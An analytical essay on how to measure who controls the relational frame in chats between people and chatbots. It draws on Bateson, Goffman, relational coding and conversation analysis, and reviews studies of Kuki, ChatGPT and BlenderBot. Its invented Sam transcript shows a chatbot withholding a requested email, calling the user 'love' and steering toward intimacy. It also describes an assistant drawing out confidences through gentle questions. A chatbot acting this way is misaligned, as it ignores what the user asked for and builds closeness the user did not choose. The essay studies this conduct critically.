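# Measuring who controls the relational frame in conversations between people and chatbots

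## What a relational frame is and what it means to control it

Every conversation between a person and a chatbot has a subject, such as an email or a bad night's sleep, and it also involves a relationship. The two may deal with each other as client and adviser, user and tool, friends, or lovers. The relational frame is the definition of the relationship that they are acting on at a given point in the conversation. It can change within a few turns, usually without either of them mentioning it. A transcript can help show whether the person or the chatbot caused the change, if the terms are defined precisely enough to apply turn by turn.

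Most of those terms are older than chatbots. In the 1950s the anthropologist Gregory Bateson led a research team in Palo Alto, California, that studied communication in families and in psychiatry. The psychiatrist Don Jackson was a member. Around the same time, the sociologist Erving Goffman described how people at work manage the impressions others form of them.

### What a message implies about the relationship

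In an essay first published in 1955 and included in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) distinguished statements like "The cat is on the mat", which is about a cat, from messages about the relationship between the speakers, such as "My telling you where to find the cat was friendly". He called the second kind metacommunicative and noted that the vast majority of them stay implicit.

Bateson's best-known example came from a San Francisco zoo, where he watched two young monkeys playing in 1952. Their movements resembled combat, but they were plainly not fighting, so they had to be exchanging some signal that amounted to "this is play". Within that frame, a nip stands for a bite but doesn't mean what a bite would mean. A frame in his sense groups certain messages together and guides the receiver in how to take them. For example, "You're in trouble now" is a threat from a manager but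 may be an endearment from a lover.

Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson turned the distinction into an axiom in *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967). They held that every communication has a content aspect and a relationship aspect, and that the relationship aspect classifies the content. *The Interactional View*, a textbook chapter on the theory by Griffin, Ledbetter and Sparks, borrows an example from the communication scholar Edna Rogers. The content of "You're late" is a fact about time. At the relationship level, the speaker is usually criticising the other person's lack of responsibility or concern, and so is also claiming the standing to criticise them.

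Jackson had a useful way to make that second level explicit. *Point of View Matters* (Ray, Trappeniers and Hale, 2019) includes a list of working assumptions from his archive, dated 1962. The last one is that a speaker can preface any statement with "I have the right to say such and such in this relationship". Adding those words before a pet name or a question about someone's childhood makes the speaker's claim to that right easy to see.

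Whether the claim is accepted depends on the other party. Goffman (1956), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, argued that anyone who appears before others projects a definition of the situation, and that the others, however passive they seem, also project one through their responses. They seldom agree fully, but reach what Goffman called a working consensus, an agreement about "whose claims concerning what issues will be temporarily honoured". For example, two friends at lunch keep up a show of affection, and a client keeps up a show of respect for a specialist's competence, even if they privately feel otherwise.

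Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974) defined frames as the principles that organise social events and people's involvement in them. In a review, Davis and Gamson (1975) found Goffman sometimes unclear on whether frames organise a person's experience of events or the events themselves. The difference matters with chatbots because a transcript records only the events. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, ran workshops in which 22 qualitative researchers worked with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity. How participants described their relationship to the system often differed from how they dealt with it. The group was small and its members had volunteered for a workshop on this subject, so the finding shows that the gap exists but not how common it is. That is still enough reason for the definition above to say "acting on", which makes the relational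 frame the one visible in the turns, whatever either party would say about it in an interview.

### An invented transcript

This invented exchange between a user called Sam and a chatbot is short enough to code by hand. U marks Sam's turns and A marks the chatbot's. Sam writes (U1), "Rough day. Can you help me write an email to my boss?" The chatbot answers (A1), "Of course, Sam. We'll get through this together. What happened?" Sam explains (U2), "She moved my deadline again." The chatbot replies (A2), "That hurts. You're becoming someone who stands up for herself. Shall we slow down before the email?" Sam says (U3), "I guess. I just need the email." The chatbot writes (A3), "We'll get there, love. First, tell me how it felt." Sam answers (U4), "Bad, honestly. You get me." The chatbot replies (A4), "I do. Look how far we've come."

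The conversation starts with a person asking a chatbot for help with an email. Eight turns later, they still haven't written the email, and they are talking as if they were close.

### Bid, uptake and what later turns presuppose

Frame control is the degree to which one party's bids change the frame while the other party's bids do not. Establishing it takes three steps, and the first is to find the bids. A bid is a turn, or part of one, that proposes or presupposes a definition of the relationship. Open proposals ("let's be friends") are easy to spot, but many bids presuppose the relationship instead. In A3, the chatbot calls Sam "love" as though they were already close. "I just need the email" is also a bid, for a plainer service relationship.

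Uptake is the other party's acceptance of a bid, shown by answering within it or repeating it. Griffin and colleagues explain that, in the Palo Alto view, classifying a relationship takes at least a statement and a response. Sam's "Bad, honestly" takes up the request to say how it felt. Sam neither answers "love" with a pet name nor objects to it. This silence falls short of uptake, but it leaves the chatbot free to go on in the same way. A refusal can be open ("please don't call me that") or partly hidden, as in U3, where "I guess" is a small concession but the next sentence rejects the proposal to slow down.

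The last step is to check what later turns presuppose. If a polite person plays along for a moment and then goes back to business, the bid had uptake but the frame did not change. Jackson's 1962 list treated each message only in relation to the one immediately before it, which he admitted was an arbitrary simplification. Two turns are too few to judge frame control. A bid has changed the frame when later turns, especially the other party's, make sense only on the new definition. "You get me" in U4 is such a turn, since few people would write it to a tool for drafting emails. "Look how far we've come" is only a bid, because the transcript ends before Sam can respond.

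On this reading, the chatbot has more frame control than Sam. Sam rejected its proposal to slow down, but the proposal prevailed one turn later. When Sam bid for a plain service, the chatbot gave a friendly phrase ("We'll get there") and no email. Sam also contributed to the frame with "You get me", a bid the chatbot accepted with "I do".

An analyst could also start earlier, at "Rough day", and read A1 as a sympathetic answer to a request for sympathy. Watzlawick's group called this problem punctuation. People pick one event in a continuous sequence as the cause and treat the next as the response. Griffin and colleagues describe a couple in which the wife nags because her husband withdraws, and he withdraws because she nags. They also retell a cartoon in which a laboratory rat boasts that it has trained the experimenter to give it food whenever it pushes a lever. No coding rule removes the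 problem entirely, but counting failed bids as well as successful ones makes the result depend less on where the analyst begins.

The definition captures only changes to the frame. Suppose a user repeatedly declares love to a bank's chatbot, and it replies each time with an account balance. Neither party changes the frame, which the bank set before the first turn. The starting frame matters because, as Goffman observed, people can choose a line of treatment at the beginning of an encounter more easily than they can alter one already under way. With chatbots, a third party, the provider, often makes that choice.

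### Topic, volume, persuasion and exit

Several simpler kinds of influence resemble frame control, and choosing the topic is the easiest to confuse with it. The therapist Jay Haley claimed in 1963 that every message is a manoeuvre to define the relationship, and that counselling succeeds when the counsellor controls that definition. He did not mean direct control over what the client does. To test his claim, Kobes and Lichtenberg (1984), in *Topic Control as Relational Control and its Effects on Counseling Outcome*, needed a countable measure, so they divided each speaker's successful topic changes by that speaker's attempts.

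Across 18 complete cases from a university counselling centre, counsellors in the successful cases did not control the topic significantly more than their clients did. Three related predictions also failed. Haley may have been wrong, although such a small sample could only have revealed a large difference. The measure may also have missed what Haley had in mind. Kobes and Lichtenberg acknowledged that they had assumed topic control reflected the aspect of the relationship Haley cared about, and that they could not properly test this assumption. A person can choose the topic without changing the relational frame. For example, if Sam stopped talking about the boss and started on a sister's wedding, and the chatbot replied "Tell me everything, love", Sam would have chosen the topic, but the frame would still be the one from A3.

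How much each party talks is an even weaker guide to who controls the frame. The chatbot writes 44 of the 73 words in the transcript. If it had only drafted the email, it would have written a much larger share and might have made no bid for closeness.

Persuasion changes what somebody believes or intends to do. A chatbot could convince Sam that the deadline is unfair while remaining an email assistant. Sam can also answer the chatbot as a friend would without believing that it is one, because a working consensus only requires people to honour a claim temporarily.

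Sam can close the app at any moment, and a threat to do so can serve as a bid, but the power to leave does not determine what the relationship is while the conversation lasts. Goffman quotes the sociologist W. F. Whyte, who asked whether the waitress or the customer gets "the jump" on the other. Waitresses often have a lower social standing than their customers and cannot stop them walking out, but a skilled waitress acts early to control how the customer behaves.

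### Two hard cases

A user might tell a chatbot to play a strict partner who gives orders and allows no argument. If the chatbot complies, it commands and the user obeys. Jackson considered the general case in a one-page note of August 1956, which Ray and colleagues also print. He wrote that when A lets B control the definition of the relationship, A "is controlling who is in control". By that reasoning, the user is in charge even while obeying the chatbot.

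This reasoning applies too broadly. Anyone who stays in a conversation is letting the other party do something, so control would always belong to whoever last gave permission. Jackson seems to have noticed the difficulty, because his 1962 list includes a reminder to clarify the cutoff for messages about messages, which would prevent an infinite regress.

On Bateson's account of play, the role-play has two frames, one inside the other. In the inner frame, the chatbot's character, a strict partner, gives the orders. The outer frame is the understanding that this is a story, which the user proposed and the chatbot took up. Goffman called this keying, which means giving a different meaning to something that already has one. John Benjamins' entry on *Frame Analysis* contrasts keying with fabrication, where somebody sets out to create a false impression. The outer frame is the relational frame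 as long as both parties can still act on it, and we can test this by looking at what happens when the user steps outside the story. If the user writes "stop, I need a pasta recipe" and gets a recipe, the user has kept frame control. If the chatbot replies "You haven't earned dinner", or resumes the strict partner role the next morning while the user is asking about a tax form, its bids are starting to change the outer frame.

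That can happen without anyone planning it. Bateson gave the example of peace-making ceremonies in the Andaman Islands, in which each side may strike the other. If participants mistake the ritual blows for real ones, the ceremony becomes a battle. When no one in a transcript tries to step outside the frame, an analyst can say little more than that the user first proposed it.

In the second case, which looks like the opposite, the assistant never gives an order. It apologises, agrees, and ends each reply with a gentle question, such as "Only if you feel like it, who do you talk to on nights like this?" or "Is there something you have never told them?" The user answers every time. A scheme that codes single turns as one-up (claiming control) or one-down (yielding it) could easily code this assistant as yielding. The three steps lead to a different conclusion. Each question presupposes a right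 to ask it, each answer grants that right, and the next question starts from there. If the user ends up confiding in the assistant as in a close friend, and the assistant made every bid in that direction, then the assistant had frame control despite its humble manner.

The evidence for this has to come from the user's later turns, for example when the user starts asking how the assistant is or mentions "our" secrets. An intimate subject is not enough, because a nurse taking a medical history also asks about sex and drinking, and the relationship stays professional. If the user had asked at the start for questions that get more personal every evening, the user would largely control the frame, for the same reason as in the role-play.

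### Control without intention

Neither case depended on what the chatbot wanted. Chatbots run on language models, which build a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the text so far. Developers shape those probabilities by training the model on a great deal of text, and then on examples or ratings of good replies. The reply also depends on the conversation itself and on the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider, developer or user places before the conversation to shape the chatbot's role. "Love" in A3 could therefore come from an instruction to be affectionate, from training that favoured warmth, or from Sam's "Rough day". In A1, the chatbot uses Sam's name before Sam has typed it, so the name came from elsewhere, possibly an account profile or a stored memory.

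Goffman's account of human interaction already allowed for control without a plan. People often project a definition of the situation out of habit or because their role requires it, and Goffman said a person had "effectively" projected one whenever others acted as if that person had. He later separated three roles that one speaker usually fills. According to EMCA Wiki, a reference site on conversation analysis, the animator speaks, the author selects the words, and the principal is the one whose beliefs or sentiments the words express. For "I do" in A4, the chatbot is the animator and arguably the author. The principal might be the company that asked for affection in the system prompt, or there might be none.

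Finding that a chatbot controls the frame means finding a pattern in bids and responses. The pattern doesn't show whether anyone designed it or whether it harms Sam, and the warmth may have begun with the user. Gulay and colleagues regard such relationships as co-created, and one of their participants said of the system, "It adapts to what you want it to be". A chatbot that only matches the user's tone has little control of the frame, even if its replies are full of endearments, while one that keeps returning to closeness after the user has asked for an email has much more.

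## Coding bids for control turn by turn

The Palo Alto group sorted exchanges into symmetrical ones, in which the partners mirror each other, and complementary ones, in which one leads and the other follows. In *Relational Communication* (1972), Philip Ericson pointed out that the group had given no rules for recognising either type in a transcript. He worked out a set of rules with Edna Rogers, whose "You're late" example appeared above. Ericson and Rogers described the rules in a 1973 article, and Rogers and Richard Farace described them again in a 1975 article.

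A coder records each turn's speaker, its grammatical form, and its response mode, which is how it responds to the previous turn. A fixed table then converts form and response mode into one of three directions. A one-up turn claims control, a one-down turn yields it, and a one-across turn does neither.

### The codes and the table

A turn takes one of five forms. An assertion is a complete statement or command, and a question is anything in interrogative form. A talk-over starts while the other person is still speaking. A non-complete trails off ("well, uh"), and "other" covers the rest.

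There are ten response modes. Support means giving or seeking agreement, help or approval, and non-support means disagreeing, rejecting or challenging. An extension continues the current theme, and Ericson also counted non-committal replies such as "I don't know" as extensions. An answer is a substantive response to a question. An instruction is a suggestion, usually softened, while an order is a bare command. A disconfirmation ignores a request that called for a response, as when one partner asks to talk about their plans and the other says "Hey, look, it's snowing!" A topic change introduces something new when no response was due. Initiation-termination opens or closes a discussion, and "other" again covers everything else.

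This is Ericson's translation table, with the response modes as rows:

| Response mode | Assertion | Question | Talk-over | Non-complete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | down | down | down | down | down |
| Non-support | up | up | up | up | up |
| Extension | across | down | up | across | across |
| Answer | up | up | up | up | up |
| Instruction | up | up | up | up | up |
| Order | up | up | up | up | up |
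| Disconfirmation | up | up | up | up | up |
| Topic change | up | up | up | up | up |
| Initiation-termination | up | up | up | across | up |
| Other | across | down | down | across | across |

Of the 50 combinations, 35 are coded as one-up, 8 as one-down and 7 as one-across. Form matters most in the extension row, which covers turns that continue a theme. In that row, a statement is coded as one-across, a question as one-down and an interruption as one-up.

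Many turns fit several response modes, so Ericson told coders to try the modes in a set order, starting with initiation-termination and then answer. Extension, support and non-support came near the end. Ericson also treated the first and last turns of every discussion as one-up by convention.

Some turns do two things, such as answering a question and then asking one. Ericson gave such turns two codes, one for how the turn responds to what came before and one for what it puts to the next speaker. *Gender Differences in Competition and Dominance during Married-Couples Group Therapy* (McCarrick, Manderscheid and Silbergeld, 1981) gave each turn only one code, based on its final part. The choice between the two methods matters a great deal when coding conversations with chatbots.

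### From single turns to two scores

Once every turn has a direction, each pair of neighbouring turns forms an exchange. A complementary exchange pairs a one-up turn with a one-down turn, in either order. In a symmetrical exchange, both turns have the same direction. Ericson called a symmetrical exchange competitive if both turns are one-up, submissive if both are one-down and neutralised if both are one-across. A transitory exchange pairs a one-across turn with a one-up or one-down turn, in either order.

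Rogers-Millar and Millar (1979), in *Domineeringness and Dominance*, separated two things that people tend to run together when they call somebody dominant. (Rogers-Millar is Edna Rogers.) One is how often a person claims control, and the other is how often the partner lets the claim stand. Written as shares, they are:

Domineeringness = the speaker's one-up turns ÷ all the speaker's turns

Dominance = the speaker's one-up turns that the partner answers with a one-down turn ÷ all the speaker's one-up turns

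If a parent speaks twenty times and gives ten orders, and a teenager argues with nine of them, the parent's domineeringness is 50% and dominance is 10%. A colleague who gives two instructions in twenty turns, and sees both accepted, scores 10% for domineeringness and 100% for dominance. Domineeringness depends only on the speaker, while dominance also depends on the partner's cooperation. Rogers-Millar and Millar found that the two scores were associated with different patterns of role strain, satisfaction and style of interaction, which is some evidence that they measure different things.

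Of the two, dominance is closer to frame control because it includes a crude check for uptake. But that check covers only the next turn, so it misses the chatbot's proposal to slow down, which succeeded later.

### Coding Sam's conversation

The table below applies Ericson's rules to the invented transcript and follows McCarrick and colleagues in coding the final part of each turn.

| Turn | Words that decide the code | Form and response mode | Direction |
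|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | "Can you help me write an email to my boss?" | question, initiation | one-up |
| A1 | "What happened?" | question, extension | one-down |
| U2 | "She moved my deadline again." | assertion, answer | one-up |
| A2 | "Shall we slow down before the email?" | question, instruction | one-up |
| U3 | "I just need the email." | assertion, non-support | one-up |
| A3 | "First, tell me how it felt." | assertion, instruction | one-up |
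| U4 | "You get me." | assertion, support | one-down |
| A4 | "Look how far we've come." | assertion, termination | one-up |

Sam and the chatbot each have three one-up turns out of four, so both score 75% for domineeringness. Only one of Sam's three one-up turns (U1) got a one-down reply, so Sam's dominance is 33%. The chatbot's dominance is 50%, because A3 got a one-down reply and A2 did not. A4 doesn't count towards the chatbot's dominance because nobody had a chance to answer it.

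The codes for U3 and A3 are fairly safe. A coder might call "First, tell me how it felt" an order instead of an instruction, but both are one-up. U1 and A4 are one-up only because of the convention about first and last turns. If these eight turns came from the middle of a longer chat, U1 would be a request for help (one-down) and A4 a continuation (one-across).

A2 is the most awkward turn to code. Under the written rules, a suggestion phrased as a question counts as an instruction, which is one-up. But Ericson's coders never classed a question as an instruction in nearly 10,000 messages. They would probably have classed A2 as an extension or a request for agreement, both of which are one-down.

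Coding only the final part of each turn also ignores how the turn begins. With two codes per turn, the analyst can pair the end of one turn with the start of the next, which better fits the idea of a claim and a reply. The analyst would then pair Sam's three one-up turns with "Of course, Sam", "That hurts" and "We'll get there", and a coder could reasonably call all three replies support.

| Version | Sam's domineeringness | Sam's dominance | Chatbot's domineeringness | Chatbot's dominance |
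|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules, final part only | 75% | 33% | 75% | 50% |
| Middle of a longer chat, with A2 as one-down | 50% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Written rules, start of each turn as the reply | 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% |

Percentages based on four turns mean little in themselves, but the direction of the changes is informative. In the last row, Sam scores 100% for dominance but still has no email. The chatbot opens every reply by agreeing, which counts as yielding, and then continues in the direction it was already going. The chatbot's 50% in that row is also odd. Sam's "I guess" counts as yielding, but "Bad, honestly" counts as an answer, and therefore as a claim to control, even though Sam is doing exactly what the chatbot asked.

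### What the studies of couples found

Ericson's own data came from 56 married couples in and around Dayton, Ohio, each with a child under twelve. With a tape recorder running, the couples talked at home about sheltering from a nuclear attack, whether a wife should have an independent career, and what to do in a tornado warning. Of 9,961 coded messages, 47% were one-across, 28% one-down and 25% one-up. Complementary exchanges made up 12% of the total, the symmetrical types together 28% and transitory exchanges 60%, although Ericson had predicted that complementary exchanges would outnumber symmetrical ones.

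The coding may partly explain this. Ericson suspected that coders defaulted to "extension" whenever they were unsure, which would raise the share of one-across codes.

Three coders agreed on 78% of codes in a first check of three transcripts, and on 86% in six others after more training. That is respectable for a scheme with 50 combinations, but the percentages are not corrected for chance. A single combination (assertion as extension) accounted for 37% of all messages, and coders who lean towards it will agree fairly often without much judgement. Talk-overs were harder to code, and two researchers working separately agreed on only 36% of the unsuccessful ones. Ericson therefore gave up independent coding for talk-overs and had colleagues check them jointly.

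Ericson also gave each spouse 28 pairs of statements from a standard personality test and counted how many dominant statements they chose. If one-up messages express a dominant personality, people with high scores should produce more of them. Across 112 people the correlation was 0.143, which was not statistically significant and would explain about 2% of the variation even if it were real. Ericson attributed this to the difference between filling in a form alone and talking with a spouse, who has some say in what happens.

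That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it can't be the whole story.

 

Rogers and Jones (1975) studied floor-holding and interruptions in 18 pairs of speakers because the one-up meaning of both behaviours seemed unmistakable. People who scored high on a personality measure of dominance held the floor longer and interrupted more. A dominant personality may show in these behaviours but hardly at all in a total that also includes every answer to a question. A description of character is still a poor substitute for coding the conversation, and a system prompt that tells a chatbot to be gentle is probably no better.

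Results also differed between versions of the coding scheme. Ericson and Rogers had adapted theirs from Robert Mark's. In *Parameters of Normal Family Communication in the Dyad*, Mark tried his scheme on fifteen upper-class and fifteen lower-class couples and found more complementary exchanges among the lower-class couples. Ericson found the reverse and thought the revised categories might be one reason.

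Later work supports looking at sequences as well as totals. McCarrick and colleagues coded five ministers and their wives over two series of group therapy. When one man made a one-down remark to another, the reply tended to be one-up, while women tended to answer each other's one-down remarks with one-down remarks. Larizza (1994), in *Interpersonal Complementarity*, found clear evidence that control by one speaker drew submission from the other, but also found an unexpected tendency for dominance to provoke more dominance. A speaker can therefore have a high count of one-up turns because they are in charge or because they are stuck in an argument.

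### Where the rules mislead with chatbots

All these studies coded conversations between people. Chatbot conversations contain a different mix of turns, and that difference alone is enough to distort the scores.

Answers are the worst case. Suppose a chatbot answers twenty factual questions from a user. Apart from the opening turn, every question is one-down and every answer one-up, so the chatbot scores close to 100% on both measures for doing what the user wanted. Only about 2.5% of messages among Ericson's couples were answers, so this quirk hardly mattered there. With an assistant, it could outweigh everything else in the scores.

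Politeness also distorts the coding of control. In the middle of a chat, "Could you write the email?" is coded one-down because it asks for help, and the draft that follows is probably coded one-up because it answers. "Write the email" is an order, so the same draft looks like compliance. The chatbot will therefore seem to control a courteous user and submit to a brusque one, even though both got the same email.

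Gentle questions produce the opposite error. The humble assistant described earlier asks each evening, "Is there something you have never told them?" A coder would probably mark that as an extension, which is one-down, and the user's confession as an answer, which is one-up. If the assistant does nothing else, its domineeringness is zero and its dominance can't be calculated, because there are no one-up turns to divide by. Yet a question limits what can sensibly come next, which is a central concern of conversation analysis. If the assistant had written "Tell me something you have never told them", the turn would have been coded one-up, although the user would have had to do almost the same thing.

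Long replies are also hard to code. Ericson counted everything a person said before the other spoke as one message, however long. A chatbot reply may contain sympathy, four paragraphs of advice and a closing question, and coding only the final part would record just the question. Coding every sentence would include the advice, but it would also give whoever writes more extra chances to claim control.

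The speakers' roles also affect the balance of control. In *The Effect of the Patient's Social Class on the Doctor's Domineeringness*, Coates, Hanks and Hoppe had 11 pre-medical and nursing students play doctors and 22 psychology students play patients. Of the patients' messages, 76% were one-down and 13% one-up. The students were following a page of instructions, so the imbalance came largely from the parts they were playing. Similarly, a chatbot whose role is to give advice will look domineering beside the person who came for it.

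Ericson regretted that transcripts lost the speakers' intonation. Text chat removes this difficulty, because the words on the screen are all that either party had. But talk-overs, which made up a quarter of the messages in Ericson's sample, mostly disappear, and with them the behaviour that Rogers and Jones found easiest to interpret.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to record whether the user asked for what the reply does. A draft email the user requested would then be coded one-across, and only what the chatbot adds unasked would be coded one-up or one-down. A3 would stay one-up, because Sam asked for an email and got an instruction to talk about feelings.

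Questions need finer categories. The *Relational Interaction Coding System*, a rival scheme, adds a mark for intensity. It codes a request for information as weakly one-down and a demand for justification ("How is it that you can believe such a thing?") as strongly one-up. That would keep an ordinary factual exchange from looking like one speaker giving up control, but the humble assistant's questions would still be coded as weakly one-down. For those, a coder could check whether the question helps with something the user has requested. "What happened?" in A1 helps with the email, but "how did it feel?" would not.

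Agreement at the start of a reply should count as yielding only if the chatbot then does what it agreed to. Checking this requires tracking a request over several turns, which Ericson's scheme doesn't do. Ericson noticed a related problem, that a message sometimes responds to an earlier turn rather than the latest one, but thought it was rare among the couples. It may be common with chatbots. For example, Sam's "I just need the email" responds to the first line.

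The design used by Coates and colleagues suggests holding role constant by comparing how doctors talk to different patients, rather than comparing doctors with patients. Each student doctor saw two patients, one described as a welfare recipient and the other as a teacher. The doctors' messages were one-up 33% of the time with the welfare recipient and 26% with the teacher. Role could not explain this significant difference because it stayed the same, although an earlier version with less experienced "doctors" had found no significant difference. Chatbot studies could likewise compare one assistant across users, or several assistants on the same request.

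Each of these changes alters the table or adds a judgement, so the old agreement figures would no longer apply, and researchers would have to measure agreement again on chatbot logs. Even with these changes, the codes would not reflect affection. All eight directions in Sam's transcript would be the same if the chatbot had never written "together" or "love".

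## What conversation analysis shows about who leads

"I just need the email" and "First, tell me how it felt" are both claims to control under the coding rules, but only the second succeeded. Conversation analysis is one way to explain the difference. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed this method in the 1960s and 1970s from recordings of ordinary talk. Its practitioners work out what a turn did from how the other person responded to it.

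### Reading a turn through the reply

Sacks and colleagues argued that taking turns obliges people to show how they understood what came before. For example, someone who responds to "It's cold in here" by shutting the window has taken the remark as a request. If they instead reply "Well, it's January", they have taken it as small talk, and the first speaker can still correct them ("No, I meant the window"). Andrei Korbut quotes this argument in *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?* and adds that these displays of understanding are easiest to see in paired actions.

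After the first half of a paired action, people expect a particular kind of second half, such as an answer to a question, or an acceptance or refusal of an offer. If the second half doesn't come, they notice and look for a reason. Other talk can come in between without cancelling the expectation. A bartender who hears "A beer, please" may ask the customer's age, and both still expect a beer or a refusal to follow.

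Sam first asks for an email to the boss. "Of course, Sam" grants the request, but the email is still due. "What happened?" resembles the bartender's question, since nobody can write the email without knowing what it's about. After Sam explains about the deadline, a draft is due, or another question that helps with one. A2 and A3 come instead of that draft. A count of one-up and one-down turns doesn't record that the email never arrives, but for a conversation analyst its absence is the main thing to explain.

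### Going first

Whoever starts a pair narrows what the other speaker can sensibly do next. The user usually sends the first message in a chat, but this advantage doesn't last, because a chatbot's reply can complete one pair and start another. In Sam's transcript, the chatbot starts a pair at the end of A1, A2 and A3. After the opening, Sam starts a pair only to renew the original request.

In A2, the chatbot asks, "Shall we slow down before the email?" This calls for a yes or a no, so Sam has to deal with the proposal before getting back to the email. Sam does both in U3, and the weak agreement there is typical, since conversation analysts have often observed that people delay or soften their refusals. In A3, the chatbot starts another pair without completing the one Sam wanted, and Sam answers.

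"I guess" is also ambiguous. It could be a lukewarm reply to the remark about Sam's pain, the compliment or the proposal in A2. The more things a chatbot says in one reply, the harder it is to tell from a short answer what the user accepted.

### The right to know

Speakers also differ in epistemic authority, the right to know about a subject and to have one's view of it count. In *The terms of agreement*, Heritage and Raymond (2005) studied how two people who agree in judging something can still compete over whose judgement carries more weight. The person who judges first may thereby claim to know best. The paper examines four ways the second speaker can agree but resist that claim by making the agreement sound independent. For example, a cook who hears "The soup is too salty" might answer "I know, I've already added water".

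The chatbot goes first in this sense in A2. "That hurts" describes Sam's feelings, which Sam has the better right to describe, and Sam had reported only a rough day and a moved deadline. "You're becoming someone who stands up for herself" is a judgement of Sam's character over time, made after two short messages. In U3, Sam doesn't clearly accept or dispute either statement, but does insist on what Sam needs, which only Sam can know.

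In A3, by contrast, the chatbot gives up some epistemic authority in the same turn that it takes over the agenda, because "tell me how it felt" treats Sam as the one who knows. Sam gives that authority back in the next message with "You get me", which credits the chatbot with understanding Sam's feelings.

### The right to decide what happens next

Deontic authority is the right to determine what people will do. Melisa Stevanovic brought the concept into conversation analysis, partly in joint work with Anssi Peräkylä in 2012. The dissertation *Deontic Rights in Interaction* (Stevanovic, 2013) analyses fifteen video-recorded planning meetings between pastors and cantors (church musicians) in Finland. The setting was useful because the hierarchy between ordinary pastors and cantors was unclear, so the recordings show them working out who could decide what.

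The encyclopedia entry *Deontic authority* (Stevanovic, 2023) stresses that a person has this authority only if others accept them as an authority in a particular domain. An imperative alone doesn't prove that the speaker has it, so the analyst has to see how the participants treat the imperative. A companion entry, *Deontic rights* (Stevanovic, 2023), separates distal claims about future action, such as whether an email will get written, from proximal claims about the conversation itself, including who may start, continue or close an exchange.

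This distinction makes A2 easier to interpret than it was in the coding table. "Shall we slow down?" leaves the decision to Sam, so it makes only a mild claim about what will happen. But it makes a stronger proximal claim, because it obliges Sam to stop and decide. Stevanovic notes that proposals often combine the two in this way.

The wording of U3 is stronger. Stevanovic cites a 1976 ranking by Susan Ervin-Tripp in which a speaker claims more authority by saying "I need a match" than "Gotta match?". By that ranking, "I just need the email" is a firm demand, although "just" makes it sound modest.

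In A3, the chatbot grants Sam the email at some later point ("We'll get there") but decides for itself what to do now ("First"). Recipients of proposals can likewise accept one kind of claim while avoiding the other. The chatbot never openly refuses, so Sam has little to object to. If every reply did this, Sam would still have the right to an email but would never receive one.

Some postponements work differently. Asking "First, what date did she move it to?" would have delayed the draft to make it better, and a student who tells a chatbot "Quiz me before you give me the answer" has asked for the delay.

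### Questions and self-disclosure in chats with Kuki

An invented transcript can't show how often people and chatbots behave like this. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (Croes, Antheunis, Goudbeek and colleagues, 2022) coded real conversations with Kuki, also known as Mitsuku. Steve Worswick developed Kuki in 2005. It plays an 18-year-old from Leeds and won the Loebner Prize, a contest for the most human-like program, five times. Kuki relied heavily on scripted responses, so the results may not hold for chatbots that run on language models.

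In the original experiment, 118 people chatted with Kuki seven times over three weeks, for at least five minutes per chat. Croes and colleagues coded the chats of 60 randomly chosen participants. They report 60 interactions in the abstract, but they analyzed all seven chats per person, or 420 in total. Coders divided the chats into utterances and marked each one as a question, a self-disclosure (a statement revealing something about the speaker) or neither. They also rated intimacy from 1, for basic facts such as age, to 3, for matters such as fears and emotions.

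| Measure | People | Kuki |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, share of utterances | 21% | 28% |
| Follow-up questions, share of utterances | 4% | 8% |
| Self-disclosures, share of utterances | 25% | 23% |
| Reciprocal self-disclosures, share of utterances | 16% | 9% |
| Average intimacy of self-disclosures (1 to 3) | 1.63 | 1.20 |

All five differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated the 420 chats as independent even though each person contributed seven. The smaller differences are therefore probably less certain than they look. People disclosed only slightly more often than Kuki did. The content of the disclosures differed more clearly, with people revealing more personal things.

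Croes and colleagues write that Kuki did not reciprocate people's disclosures, but that is too strong given the 9% in the table. Their definition of a reciprocal disclosure also includes answers to questions, so people may have scored higher partly because Kuki asked more questions than they did.

People disclosed more in chats where Kuki asked more questions, and when its questions were more intimate, so were the disclosures. Kuki's disclosures were not significantly linked to how often people disclosed. This fits the idea that Kuki's questions prompted the disclosures, but the analysis compared whole chats, so it can't show which came first. A talkative user might also have prompted more questions. The link between questions and disclosures was no stronger in the seventh chat than in the first.

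Ericson's rules code many questions as yielding, so they would make Kuki appear to follow. Conversation analysis treats the same questions as the first halves of question-and-answer pairs, and by that measure Kuki led more often than its users did. The resulting conversations were closer to interviews than to friendships, since Kuki asked more and its users revealed more. This kind of questioning is not limited to scripted chatbots. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes the persistent questions of a newer chatbot called Day.

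### Students with ChatGPT and BlenderBot

People who use a chatbot for their own work may take the lead much more. In *An exploratory study on agency negotiations in student–chatbot conversations*, Einarsson and Pashevich (2026) applied conversation analysis to 503 chats donated by eight Danish university students. They identified patterns across three main types of activity and examined how agency, roughly the capacity to act and decide, is negotiated along three dimensions, using terms from the sociologist Anthony Giddens: signification (what things mean), domination (who controls resources), and legitimation (which norms justify an action). In a chat about an essay, for example, these could be what counts as a good argument, who writes a paragraph, and whether it is proper for ChatGPT to write it.

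Einarsson (2025), in *TLHE project presentation 2025*, reports that the students used ChatGPT for purposes including automating tasks, distilling knowledge and exploring ideas. ChatGPT also guided some processes, but the students led these. Einarsson doubts that a chatbot in this position is a learning partner or collaborator. The full title of the 2026 article begins with bare commands, "explain. write. edit. summarise". A student who types them decides what happens next and leaves ChatGPT to respond.

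Einarsson and Pashevich acknowledge that eight students is a very small group. Each student donated about 63 chats on average, so one person's habits could account for much of a pattern. Students may also have withheld chats in which they confided in ChatGPT, and those would matter most for the relational frame.

Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025), in *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, set a more social task, asking 32 Hungarian-speaking university students to get to know BlenderBot, an early language-model chatbot from Meta, by chatting in English on three consecutive days. The 96 conversations contained 3,508 utterances. The researchers studied common ground, the knowledge that speakers assume they share. Some of it exists before a conversation, such as facts about a television series, and some emerges as speakers learn about each other.

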